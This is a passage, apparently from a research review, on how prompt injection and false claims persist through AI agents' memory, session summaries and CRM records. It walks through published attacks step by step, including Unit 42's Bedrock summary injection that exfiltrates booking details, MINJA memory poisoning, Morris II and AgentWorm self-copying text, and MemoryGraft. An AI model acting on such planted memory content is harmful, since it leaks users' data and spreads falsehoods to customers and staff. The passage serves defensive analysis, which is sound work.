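Removing the first arrow gives the best result because everything else depends on it, but removing it only stops text that arrives afterwards. If the claim is already in the account note, the other two agents can still carry it into the help article.

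The graph shows where text could go but not how likely it is to get there. If each agent independently passed the claim on half the time, it would reach the help article in one case out of eight. The claim can spread without any agent following a planted instruction, although planted text could also include a request to copy it onwards.

Real systems may have many more arrows. An agent that can read and update all four fields, much as ServiceNow's record-management agent can within its tables, creates an arrow from each field to every other, for a total of 12 instead of 3. Removing the arrow from lead to note then doesn't stop injected text from spreading, because the agent can copy the lead description straight into a help article. The supplier would have to remove all three arrows that start at the lead description.

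The same paths between records can also leak private information. Anyone can read a published help article, so even without an attacker, a detail from one customer's account note could become public if the agent copies it into a case resolution and then into an article.

An employee who carelessly copies text from one record to another can start the same chain. But a sales representative who has spoken to the buyer may remember where the claim came from. An agent begins its next session with an empty context, so it can rely only on the note.

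### Does write access add entry points?

The chain still begins at the web form the supplier had before, so one could argue that write access makes an attack more damaging without giving attackers a new way in.

The answer depends on what counts as part of the attack surface. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, include the program functions through which data enters or leaves a system, the channels that connect it to the outside, and stored items, such as files and database records, that the system shares with a potential attacker. They do not simply count these, because some are more useful to an attacker than others. Each contributes

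damage potential ÷ effort

where damage potential depends on things such as the privileges an attacker would gain, and effort depends on the access rights the attacker has to acquire first. A larger total does not mean that the system has more flaws. It means that an attacker can probably exploit the existing ones with less effort or to greater effect.

The objection is correct that write access adds no new way into the system from outside, such as a web form, mailbox or phone line. Both Costello's user and the attacker in the Einstein demonstration used an existing entry point.

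However, it omits exit points. Under this definition, a function that writes to shared storage is an exit point, so a tool that updates tickets adds one. Costello's user received the restricted text through such a write.

The internal fields are harder to classify. Manadhata and colleagues had programs such as mail servers in mind, and they describe stored items that both the system and the attacker can see. The buyer cannot see the supplier's account notes, so on a strict reading the notes do not count. But the definition is meant to capture every resource an attacker can use to send data into the system, and the buyer's text does reach other agents through the note. Putting a false statement into a help article also takes less effort than it did. An outsider once needed an employee's account or mistake, and now a web form may be enough. The lower effort raises the article's contribution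 to the attack surface, even if the article is not considered an entry point.

One experiment suggests that agents' own notes can have little effect on how many agents act unsafely. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested three agents that shared a store containing a withdrawn fact. On average, 1.32 of the three took an unsafe action because of that fact when the agent that made the decision recorded it in the store, and 1.23 did when it recorded nothing. Most of the error's spread therefore came from reading the same store. The notes did raise agreement between the agents from 81.7% to 96.3%, which made a second agent's opinion a less useful check. But all three agents could read the withdrawn fact directly, whereas a support agent that opens only the supplier's account note would never see the buyer's comment. The claim about 60-day credit could reach that agent only because another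 agent had written it down.

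## Transcripts, summaries and notes that return as context

A conversation can return to an agent's context even if nobody asks the agent to change a record. The software saves what the customer and the agent said, and the same agent or a different one later reads that text, either word for word or after a model has rewritten it.

### Four ways an agent reads a conversation again

*Solving LLM Amnesia*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, explains that a language model keeps nothing between requests, so during a session most chatbots send it the whole conversation each time. This replayed text is the history, *H*. It contains the exact words of the customer, the agent and the tools, with markers that show who or what produced each part. Any hostile text in the conversation is sent again too, which is how the planted cases reached the model in the attack on Salesforce Einstein.

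The history leaves the context when the session ends, but some software carries a summary into the next one. A model condenses the conversation, and the software adds the result to the system instructions that the agent receives when the user returns. If *M* is the text of the saved summaries, the new session starts with

*S*′ = *S* + *M*

instead of *S* alone. Everything in *M* comes from an old conversation, yet the model now reads it alongside the company's own instructions.

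A model can also pick out single facts, such as a delivery address or a preferred time to call, and save each as a separate entry. Later sessions retrieve the entries closest in meaning to the new request. Amazon's AgentCore Memory works roughly this way, according to Tutorials Dojo's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory Cheat Sheet*. A short entry leaves out the surrounding conversation, so the conditions and doubts attached to a statement can be lost. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (August 2026) describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page whose hidden text names a firm as the official provider of emergency bookings, and saves the claim as a fact. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends the firm.

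CRM vendors also use conversations to create and update records. If a customer mentions a budget in an email, one of Oracle's sales agents suggests a value for the Budget field, which a salesperson then confirms (Oracle's *Opportunity Updates Without Data Entry*). As soon as a support case closes, a Microsoft agent can draft a help article from the case and its notes, conversations and emails (Microsoft's *Update knowledge base using customer knowledge management agent*). ServiceNow (2025) offers a similar feature that uses resolution notes, chat transcripts and case details. Salesforce saves such articles as drafts and tells staff to check them before publishing. Microsoft's agent can publish its articles automatically, according to a company notice that itelio reposted.

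| Form of reuse | Who wrote the text that returns | What the rewriting can lose | Who reads it next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay within a session | The customer, the agent and its tools | Nothing | The same agent, at the next turn |
| Summary carried forward | A model | Exact wording, and often the speaker | The same agent, when the user returns |
| Facts in a memory store | A model | The speaker, conditions, and the surrounding conversation | Any session that retrieves the entry |
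| CRM fields and help articles | A model, sometimes with an employee's approval | The speaker, and the fact that the text began as conversation | Employees, other agents and, for public articles, customers |

### Why a transcript is harder to judge than a form

Everything in the comments box on the supplier's website comes from the person who filled in the form, so the supplier could mark the whole field as outside text. A call transcript records at least two speakers, the customer and the supplier's own representative. If the supplier trusts the whole transcript, it accepts whatever the customer claimed, but treating it all as outside text also discounts what the representative promised, which is often the reason for keeping the transcript.

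Labelling each line with its speaker solves only part of the problem, because staff on the phone repeat what they hear to confirm it, and an agent that restates a request before answering does the same. The customer's claim then appears on a line labelled as the company's. An agent can also make errors of its own. In Banerjee and colleagues' logged run, the agent disowned a correct result, so anyone summarising that transcript would find the false statement on the company's side.

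A summary may then leave out the speakers altogether for brevity, shortening "the customer said that finance had approved 60-day credit" to "60-day credit approved". In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, models dropped the source of nearly every malicious text they condensed, and summarising a sales call is a similar task.

### The supplier's call with the buyer

Suppose the supplier records its sales calls. The agent's briefing for a call with the buyer mentions 60-day credit because the buyer typed it into the web form. When the buyer brings up the terms again on the call, the representative checks the briefing and says they are on file. The transcript now contains two lines about credit, one from each side. The representative has not been especially careless, since the briefing came from the supplier's own CRM.

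A model summarizes the call in three points: the customer wants two cold-storage units in May, the customer has 60-day credit, and the representative will send a quote by Friday. None of the points names a source. This does little harm for the first and last, because the buyer decides what to order and the representative decides when to send the quote. But the finance department sets credit terms and took no part in the call, and the summary presents the 60-day credit no differently from the other two points.

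When the representative asks the agent to open an account and log what matters, the agent has both the lead and the call summary in its context. Because the two agree, it writes approved 60-day credit into the account note. They look like independent sources, but both go back to the buyer. A reviewer who traced the note to the call would find an employee confirming the terms, and would find the mistake only by checking what that employee had been reading.

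### Salesforce's system for turning calls and emails into record changes

Salesforce's Sales Agent reads emails, call transcripts and other activity connected with a sale, and recommends changes to the opportunity record, such as a new stage or next step. Gong, Shu and Joshi report 1.04 million recommendations a month for 13,000 sellers, or about 80 per seller, in *How an AI CRM System Generated 1M+ Recommendations While Maintaining Data Integrity*, an article on the company's engineering blog.

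The system has nine hours each night to process hundreds of thousands of opportunities, and the material for one can run to 27,000 tokens. To finish in time, the team limited the emails to recent threads and let the system use voice-call transcripts when it cannot quickly get a video-call transcript. The model may therefore miss an older message that contradicts a recent claim, such as an email from the finance department refusing the credit.

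Every recommendation includes a reason and citations that link to specific lines in a transcript or email. This preserves much of the provenance that the supplier's account note lost. A representative who followed the citation for 60-day credit might find the buyer's own sentence and realise that nobody in finance had commented on the terms. But the citation could also lead to the line where the representative confirmed them, so the reader still has to judge whether the speaker had the authority to do so.

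The agent works with what Gong and colleagues call an elevated context, meaning that it can read data that some of its users cannot. According to Salesforce's *Agentforce for Sales Pipeline Management Implementation Guide* (2025), administrators give the agent its own user account, with one permission set for opportunities and another for viewing all calls, and the agent needs read and write access to each opportunity it works on. Before the system displays a recommendation, it checks whether the user may see the underlying data, and withholds the details if not. This protects against a leak like the one Costello demonstrated on ServiceNow, in which an agent put restricted text where a user could read it. However, Gong and colleagues describe the check only for displayed recommendations, not for values that the system writes directly, and the check does not test whether a statement is true.

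By default the agent only suggests changes, but administrators can let it make changes without asking. Gong and colleagues describe companies starting with human review and then automating one field at a time, based on each field's sensitivity. The supplier could automate the next-step field and keep payment terms under review. This would help, but a next step such as "send the contract with 60-day terms" would still enter the claim through the automated field.

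Gong and colleagues report that the system cut the time spent on manual updates by 75%. They give no error rate and do not report how often sellers open the citations. Checking every citation would use up some of the time saved. When the system updates a field automatically, nobody checks the citation before the change takes effect.

Other vendors also offer updates without review. A Microsoft feature searches recent emails between sellers and customers for details such as budget and timeline, then suggests or makes changes to opportunities. A sales tool from Outreach can write values into a record without any action by the seller, according to Outreach's *Deal Agent FAQ*. The tool also refreshes a summary of each deal every 24 hours from 10 calls, 80 emails and CRM fields such as the amount and stage, so the summary combines customers' statements with the company's own data.

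### Planted text in an Amazon Bedrock session summary

A summary can preserve instructions as well as false statements. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, demonstrated this in October 2025 on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building AI agents. When a developer switches on the service's memory feature, a model summarises each session after it ends. The service stores the summary under that user's identifier and loads it when the user returns (AWS's *Retain conversational context across multiple sessions using memory*). AWS keeps summaries for 30 days by default, and a developer can choose any period up to 365 days.

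For Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, Royce Lu and Jay Chen built and attacked a travel chatbot that could book and cancel trips and read web pages. They used Amazon's Nova Premier model and its standard prompts, and left off Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter for harmful content and prompt attacks.

1. The attacker publishes a guide to national parks, with instructions on the page that visitors cannot see.
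2. The attacker persuades a user to give the page's address to the chatbot.
3. The chatbot reads the page and answers normally, because the instructions target the model that will later summarise the session.
4. After the session, that model includes the instructions in its summary, under an invented topic.
5. The user returns several days later to book a trip, and Bedrock loads the summary into the chatbot's system instructions.
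6. The chatbot makes the booking and also sends the booking details to the attacker's server, using its tool for reading web pages. The user sees only an ordinary confirmation.

The planted text entered the first session as tool output and the second as part of the system instructions. The software puts its summaries there, so the text gained authority without anyone at the company approving it.

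Amazon's standard summary prompt instructs the model to cover two topics, the user's goals and the assistant's actions, without leaving out any detail. It has no separate topic for claims from web pages or other people. The prompt also includes earlier summaries, so the model could copy a planted sentence into a new summary, where it could remain after Amazon deletes the old one at the end of its retention period. Unit 42 did not test whether this happens.

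Amazon told the researchers that the problem was easy to mitigate with Guardrails and its policy against prompt attacks. The researchers agreed that this protection, together with a standard prompt that screens user input, would stop this specific attack. They regard prompt injection as an unsolved weakness of language models and do not call their result a flaw in Bedrock. They report no success rate, and each user had a separate memory, which limited the attack's reach. Amazon has since renamed the service Bedrock Agents Classic and closed it to new customers, but existing customers can still use it.

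The demonstration needed a user to give the agent a stranger's link. An attack on a CRM agent that summarises its sessions may not need such a user, because the agent routinely reads web forms and emails from strangers. Unit 42 also warns that documents, outside data services and user-supplied text could carry the injected text instead of the web page.

### MINJA and a memory shared between users

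Some agents keep one memory for all their users. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user can poison such a memory just by asking questions. The attack is called MINJA (Memory INJection Attack).

The agents in the study save each question together with the reasoning that followed. For a new question, an agent retrieves the three to five most similar past cases and uses them as worked examples. In one experiment, the attacker wants questions about one hospital patient to return another patient's data. The attacker asks a normal question about the first patient and adds a claim that the data has moved to the second patient's file. The agent acts on the claim, looks up the wrong patient and saves the case. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the claim, and the agent fills in the missing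 part from its saved cases. Eventually the memory holds an ordinary question paired with wrong reasoning. Another user who asks about the first patient may then receive an answer modelled on that case.

The researchers tested this on three kinds of agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each agent and data set, they chose nine pairs for the agent to confuse, such as two patients or two products. They submitted 10 or 15 attack questions for each pair, mixed with 30 or 50 unrelated questions from other users. Injection success is the share of attack questions for which the agent produced the wrong reasoning. Attack success is the share of other users' later questions about the targeted patient, drug, product or term that led to the wrong reasoning.

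| Agent and what the attack changed | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records, patient (MIMIC-III data) | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medical records, medication (eICU data) | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, product | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping, product | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions, answer | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
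| Multiple-choice questions, answer | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |
| Average | | 98.2% | 76.8% |

Attackers could nearly always get the false case into memory, but its effect on later questions varied. Performance on unrelated questions fell by less than two percentage points for the medical and shopping agents, so a general quality check would probably miss the attack. For the multiple-choice agent, it fell by ten points.

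User feedback offered little protection. The shopping agent saved only cases that the user had judged satisfactory, but the user who rates a poisoned case is the attacker. A company that lets customers confirm a chat summary before storing it would have the same problem, because the buyer would confirm the 60-day credit.

These rates do not carry over directly to a CRM, because a model is meant to imitate a worked example but uses an account note only as information. The attack also depends on shared memory. Giving each user a separate memory, as in the Bedrock test, would confine the damage unless the attacker took over someone else's account. CRM records, however, are shared between employees, so a note from one buyer's call can enter the context when a different employee opens the account.

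### The re-test with correct records already in memory

The medical agent in MINJA started with only four records, and the other two agents started with none. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues examined what happens when the memory already holds correct information. They repeated the patient attack on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B with 50 different wordings, and also tested two defences. Some runs started with six records in memory, of which four were general medical questions and two were correct answers about the targeted patient.

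| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved per question | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six correct records | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six correct records | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six correct records | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

Six records were enough to stop most attacks when the agent retrieved three at a time. Retrieving five or ten brought the poisoned records back into the context. Those runs also used four attack questions instead of two, but that change alone made almost no difference.

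Memory can be poisoned even when the attack success rate is low. With Llama, the injection success rate was 99.95% even when attack success was zero. The agent had stored the false cases but was not using them. A developer who later raised the number of retrieved records, perhaps to improve the answers, would bring them back into use.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard in a hospital system with millions of records, but they tested only one pair of patients and one question, about the length of an intensive care stay. Their attacker submitted two or four questions, far fewer than in the original experiments. The agent compared questions by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another. This favours short questions about the same patient over poisoned ones that also mention a second patient.

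The number of stored records may matter less than their subject. Dong and colleagues varied the number of harmless stored questions that did not concern the target. Raising it from 25 to 100 reduced attack success from 68.9% to 31.1% on the MIMIC-III data, where questions about different patients look much alike. On the eICU data, attack success fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and for the shopping agent it hardly changed. An agent that retrieves only a handful of records is protected when those are correct records about the same subject, but even millions of records about other subjects may never displace the poisoned ones.

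A later experiment fits this explanation. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, ran a similar attack on a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent that answered employees' questions about company policy. The memory held 20 legitimate entries, more than three times as many as in the re-test. The undefended agent still gave the attacker's answer in 65.3% of 150 trials. When the false entry was not in the context, the agent often answered that it did not know, which suggests the memory held little on the disputed points. Every entry had a digital signature, but the agent signs whatever it writes, so the false entries had valid signatures too.

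The supplier's buyer is a new customer, and the CRM has no earlier invoices or letters from finance that could displace the claim. An agent that looks up the buyer's credit terms will find the same claim in the lead, the call summary and the account note, so retrieving more records would not help.

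## When an agent's output becomes its own later input

In the supplier's chain of three agents, the buyer's claim about 60-day credit travelled from the lead to a help article and stopped there. Suppose the agent that writes account notes also looks up help articles on payment terms. The article then leads back to the notes:

account note → case resolution → help article → account note

In a feedback loop, an agent writes text that it or another agent later reads as context. The loop is closed when the text can return to the kind of record it came from and go through the same steps again.

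A closed loop is harder to clean up than a chain. If an employee corrects the buyer's account note but overlooks the article, the next agent to update the account may put the claim back. The claim can also reach unrelated customers, because an agent that opens an account for another company finds the same article.

### Copying, reinforcement and imitation

Copying happens when planted text causes an agent to write more copies of it. The text may include an instruction to copy it, or it may be the kind of detail that belongs in the records the agent fills in, like the buyer's claim.

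The more copies of a claim already exist, the more strongly it is reinforced. If an agent retrieves the five passages closest to a question about credit and three of them hold the same claim, only two places remain for anything that contradicts it, such as an email from finance. The copies can also look like independent confirmation, as the lead and the call summary did. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that the credit is real, and each independent record that mentions it triples the odds. Three such records raise the odds to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. But if all three come from the buyer's web form, they should count as one record, which makes the odds 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

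Imitation occurs when an agent repeats what its memory records as a past success. Suppose the support agent cancels the buyer's late-payment fee, and the software saves this as a good example. When another customer complains about a fee, the agent retrieves the example, cancels that fee too, and saves a second case. Searching for repeated wording would find copied text but could miss an imitated decision, because the two cases may not share a sentence. MINJA, the attack on shared memory, also relied on imitation.

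### Errors that return without an attacker

The same problem can arise without anyone lying. The buyer might only have asked whether 60-day credit was possible. If a model shortened the question to "60-day credit" in a call summary, the agents would pass on the mistake just as they would the false claim, and a filter that looks for hostile text would find nothing.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) calls this error propagation. When an agent retrieves a stored run as an example, a mistake in that run can spread to similar tasks. This does not always happen, because some retrieved examples had little influence on the agent's output.

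An error can also outlive the record that introduced it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studied agents that store rules, summaries and skills drawn from their own work. In what the paper calls error reproduction, a faulty rule guides the next task, and the agent draws a new rule from the result that contains the same error. Deleting the first rule then leaves the later rules in place.

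Their alternative stores only what the agent did and what happened, and works out fresh guidance for each task. Across several benchmarks and models, it had a higher overall success rate on unseen tasks than the other memory designs they tested, and the lowest average cost in model calls. The supplier could apply this by keeping the call transcript and summarising it again whenever someone needs a summary. An error in one summary would then not feed into the next, but a false statement by the buyer would still be in the transcript, and every new summary could repeat it.

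### When a loop grows and when it dies out

Whether copies multiply depends on how many new records each poisoned record leads to. Let *n* be the number of times agents read a poisoned record before somebody cleans it up, *r* the chance that an agent complies on each reading, and *w* the number of new poisoned records it writes when it does. To comply here means to pass the content on, whether or not the content asks for it. The average number of new poisoned records from each existing one is

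*R* = *n* × *r* × *w*

(*R* stood for the set of reachable fields earlier, but here it is a number.)

Suppose a poisoned record is read five times, and each reading has a 10% chance of producing three new poisoned records. *R* is then 5 × 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, so each generation of records is on average 1.5 times as large as the last. If the supplier adds a check that stops half the writes, *R* falls to 0.75 and the generations shrink.

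| Generation | New records at *R* = 1.5 | New records at *R* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the planted record) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 58 | 0.06 |
| Total for generations 0 to 10 | 171 | 3.8 |

When *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the planted record, is 1 ÷ (1 − *R*). For the checked system, this is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 records. An imperfect check can therefore end the spread if it brings *R* below 1. Halving the number of readings through faster clean-up, or halving the chance of compliance, would have the same effect.

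These are averages, and a single planted record often dies out. With the same figures, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that no agent complies in five readings. Including chains that start and then stop, a record with *R* = 1.5 dies out about 73% of the time. But if an attacker submits ten leads and each spreads or dies out independently, there is about a 96% chance that at least one keeps spreading.

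The model does not include time, so the same growth could take a week in a busy support department and years in a quiet one. It also treats *n*, *r* and *w* as fixed. In practice, copies that answer the same question compete for the same places in the context, so each is read less often as their number rises. Language models may reword the text until it no longer has an effect, or an employee may notice a later copy after missing earlier ones. Independent new submissions from outside do not count towards *R*.

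A single value for the whole company can also hide a loop between two groups of records or agents. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives an example with invented numbers. A compromised agent in the first group compromises on average 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in the second. A compromised agent in the second group compromises on average 0.45 others in its own group and 0.55 in the first. The attack would die out in either group alone, but because each group also compromises agents in the other, the number of compromised agents grows by about 9% per generation.

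In general, let *a* and *d* be the numbers within each group, both below 1, and let *b* and *c* be the numbers that cross between them. The combined system grows if

*b* × *c* > (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*)

In Matsuoka's example, 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, which exceeds 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375. The supplier could make the same mistake by testing its account notes and help articles separately. Each might pass, even though each supplies material for the other.

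### Loops that companies build on purpose

Feedback loops are useful because they let an agent build on earlier work. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Agentic CRM in the flow of work* described agents that update the CRM with information from emails and meetings. The updated data then leads to better suggestions for sellers and other agents, in what Microsoft calls a "compounding value loop". The agents it describes also draft follow-up messages, and customers' replies would provide material for the next round.

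Microsoft is promoting a product, but the benefit is plausible. Sellers dislike data entry, so records go out of date, and an agent that updates them after every meeting could prevent this. The same loop can also save and reuse a false statement a customer makes in a meeting. The article says that governance and security are part of the platform but doesn't explain how the agents would treat such a statement.

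*CRMWeaver* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how designers can control the loop from an agent's output back to its input. It describes a business agent, developed at Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall group, that answers questions about CRM data using a small language model and a shared memory of guidelines. Each guideline explains how to solve a type of task. For a new request, the agent retrieves the most relevant guideline and adds it to the context. If no stored guideline is similar enough, a more powerful model, o3-mini, works through the task. A model then turns that run into a general guideline, and a verification step decides whether to store it.

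On CRMArena-Pro, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, the agent averaged 55.6 points out of 100 on business customers' data and 57.1 on consumer data. Without the memory, it scored 54.5 and 55.3. The memory added only 1.1 and 1.8 points, and most of the agent's improvement over the untrained model came from training.

The design limits copying because the small model reads the memory but does not write to it. In the tests on business data, only about 3% of tasks triggered an update. Once a guideline is stored, similar tasks do not need new ones, so one bad entry would not produce many more. But a wrong guideline that passed verification might last, because the agent would keep finding it for similar tasks and would not request a replacement from the stronger model. Lai and colleagues did not test the memory against an attacker.

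### Morris II and copying between mailboxes

Researchers have demonstrated self-copying text most fully with email. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) presents Morris II, a piece of text that spreads between email assistants. It is named after a 1988 internet worm, a program that spread by copying itself from one computer to the next.

1. The attacker sends an email that contains planted instructions.
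2. The recipient's assistant stores the email with the rest of the correspondence.
3. The recipient later asks for a draft, and the assistant retrieves the planted email along with others.
4. The model writes the draft, repeats the instructions in it, and adds private details from the other emails.
5. The recipient sends the draft, and the next person's assistant stores it.

The team built its own assistant and gave it 100 emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, an American energy company whose correspondence became public. They added the planted email to each employee's collection and generated 3,000 drafts with Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails for a draft, the whole attack worked about 20% of the time for replies and for drafts that the assistant expanded. It worked less often when the user supplied only a subject line, because the assistant was less likely to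 retrieve the planted email.

At that rate, an infected mailbox produces on average one new infection for every five drafts. *R* would exceed 1 if the user sent more than five drafts before anyone removed the planted email, and each went to someone with the same kind of assistant and an uninfected mailbox. But 20 emails were about a fifth of each collection. In a mailbox with thousands of messages, the planted email would compete with far more emails. The planted email's opening words also mattered, and a version that began with a generic greeting appeared only 19.5% of the time even when the assistant retrieved 70% of a collection.

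A second experiment followed the text through a chain of 20 employees. The researchers put the planted email directly into the first context and used each draft as the planted email for the next employee, so retrieval could not fail. Up to the eleventh employee, the drafts both copied the text and exposed private details more than 90% of the time. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails were in the context. With ten emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro ended at 64%.

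These models are now old. The planted text was also visible in the drafts, so an attentive user could have deleted it. Cohen and colleagues did not attack any existing product.

A newer experiment suggests that copying works less well when a model has to restate the text. *AgentWorm* (2026) covered 2,250 trials on agents that keep standing instructions in a file and load it at every start. According to Matsuoka, the agents ran on OpenClaw, a widely available agent framework, in an isolated test system, and 63% of the attacks succeeded from start to finish. Once the planted text was in the file, it survived all five restarts in every trial, and no agent removed it.

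The agents then passed the attack on to others, up to a limit of five steps. The chains averaged more than four steps when agents sent a web address or a ready-made file, but 3.0 when they had to express the attack in their own words, because its meaning drifted. CRM agents mostly summarise, so a long instruction might lose its meaning in the same way, while a short claim such as "60-day credit approved" has less detail to lose.

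### Zombie Agents and repeated exposure

In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attack from a single web page could last through many later tasks. Their agents used either Gemini 2.5 Flash or GLM-4.7-Flash and could search the web, read pages and run commands. The researchers first gave an agent tasks that led it to the attacker's page, then gave it 20 unrelated tasks and recorded how often it still carried out the attacker's commands.

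One type of agent remembered only its most recent steps, so older text dropped out as new text arrived. After three rounds of exposure, ordinary planted instructions disappeared once the memory filled up. The researchers' version remained throughout because it told the agent to revisit the attacker's page before every action, and each visit brought in a fresh copy. This loop depends on a page outside the agent's memory, so blocking or removing that page would break it.

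The other type searched a database of 3,000 entries. After 300 visits to the attacker's page, it had stored about 240 copies of the planted text, compared with about 100 for ordinary planted instructions. When the agent retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated task, about 23 were copies. The copies were less than a tenth of the database but nearly half of what the agent read. This overrepresentation is the first part of reinforcement. The experiment did not test the second part, whether the agent trusted the text more because it appeared so often.

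The researchers arranged 300 visits, so the 240 stored copies amount to less than one per visit and are not evidence that the planted text multiplied on its own. An attacker could produce similar repetition by submitting many leads through a web form, but each would be a new entry from outside rather than a copy the agent made from an earlier one.

The success rate of attacks depended heavily on how the agent saved its experience. Attacks succeeded about 77% of the time when it stored its raw history, compared with about 12% when a model first wrote a reflection on the session and between 3% and 15% when the model condensed the session into lessons. The model often removed the planted instructions as irrelevant when rewriting. CRM notes and call summaries are closer to reflections and lessons than to a raw history, so the lower rates are probably a better guide for them. However, those rates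 apply to commands, not to plausible statements about a customer, which a summary is meant to keep.

### MemoryGraft and the imitation of past successes

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted false records of successful tasks in the memory of DataInterpreter, running on GPT-4o. DataInterpreter is an agent that writes and runs code to analyse data. Like the agents that MINJA targeted, it reuses saved cases as examples, and it adds a case whenever it completes a task successfully.

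The attacker supplied what looked like ordinary documentation containing code. The agent ran the code, which created a memory of 110 cases. A hundred described sound practice. The other ten recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks and marking the result as valid, but were labeled as approved methods.

The researchers then made 12 routine requests, such as cleaning a data set or preparing a report. Of the 48 cases the agent retrieved, 23 (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned cases made up only 9.1% of the memory. One reason is that the agent combined a keyword search with a similarity search, so a case had to rank highly in only one of them. The researchers also wrote both the poisoned cases and the requests, and they tested only 12 requests.

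Srivastava and He conclude that the agent adopts the unsafe methods and that its behaviour drifts over time, but their figures cover only retrieval. They do not report how often the agent followed a poisoned example, or whether it then saved the result as another success, the two steps through which its poisoned output would become later input.

### How much of the loop each experiment covered

| | Planted text enters the store | A later task brings it back | The agent acts on it | New copies lead to further copies |
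|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, Morris II | Researchers placed it there | Yes | Yes | Yes, through 20 mailboxes, with retrieval guaranteed |
| *AgentWorm* | Yes | Yes, at every start | Yes | Yes, up to the limit of five steps |
| Yang and colleagues, Zombie Agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by visiting the attacker's page again |
| Srivastava and He, MemoryGraft | Yes | Yes | Not measured | Not measured |

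Results from different rows cannot simply be combined. Matsuoka's rule for judging such attacks is that evidence for every step shows that each is feasible, but not that the whole sequence has occurred or that the success rates would stay the same. For example, an agent that readily retrieves planted text may seldom obey it, or may obey it but lack permission to write.

None of these experiments used a CRM. The closest parallel may be AgentHopper, one of three self-replicating attacks in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of prompt injection. The demonstration used shared code repositories to store planted text and spread it between programmers' AI assistants. CRM records are similarly shared, but employees and agents mostly add summaries to them rather than pass on whole files.

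In the published attacks on Salesforce and ServiceNow, planted text never made an agent write more copies of it for other agents to read. No work discussed here documents a self-sustaining loop in a live CRM. As of 5 August 2026, Matsuoka had found no public case of the complete attack he analysed, but that attack ends in mass data deletion and is much more elaborate than a false claim moving between notes and articles.

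The simpler kind of loop could easily go unreported. If the supplier's help article had spread 60-day terms to thirty accounts, the finance department would find thirty ordinary notes that agreed with published guidance and might assume someone had approved the policy.

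## How often planted content is stored, recalled and acted on

Planted content affects a later session only if an agent stores it, it is still there when that session begins, an agent retrieves it, and an agent acts on it. The buyer's claim about 60-day credit meets all four conditions if the agent writes it into the account note, nobody corrects the note, a support agent opens the account when the buyer complains, and that agent cancels the late-payment fee.

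The probability of the whole sequence is

*P* = *P*(stored) × *P*(still present, if stored) × *P*(retrieved, if still present) × *P*(acted on, if retrieved)

Each factor counts only the cases that got through the previous step. If each of the four steps succeeded 80% of the time, the whole attack would succeed 41% of the time, so a single step's success rate can make an attack look much more reliable than it is.

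### What an "attack success rate" counts

Four studies measured parts of the sequence from storage to recall to action. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduced MPBench, a benchmark that tests storage and later use separately. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed planted content from storage to a recorded effect outside the agent. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked planted content over up to 60 sessions. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, September 2026) tested two agents built around a harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and sessions.

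All four report an attack success rate, but the term means something different in each.

| Study | What its attack success rate counts | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| MPBench | The planted content is in memory after the session | Stored |
| MemSecBench (end to end) | The agent stored, recalled and used the content, with a recorded outside effect | All four |
| MemoryDojo | The agent obeyed the text in the session in which it first read it | None, because the effect is immediate |
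| Harness study (cross-session) | The agent leaked data in a later session | Retrieved and acted on |

### Storage and later use in MPBench

MPBench has 3,240 attack cases. In each one, an agent does a routine task with an email, a file, a web page or other material that contains planted content. The researchers then inspect the agent's memory, start a new session with a related request, and check whether the planted content influences the response. A separate model judged both results. The agents were OpenClaw and Hermes, two personal assistants that keep memories between sessions. Both ran on the GPT-OSS-120B model with their default settings.

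Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which text enters memory:

1. An instruction tells the agent to save something, and the agent saves it.
2. A standing rule in the system instructions tells the agent to keep useful information, and the model decides what qualifies.
3. The software condenses a long conversation into a shorter record.
4. The agent turns a completed task into a procedure for future use.

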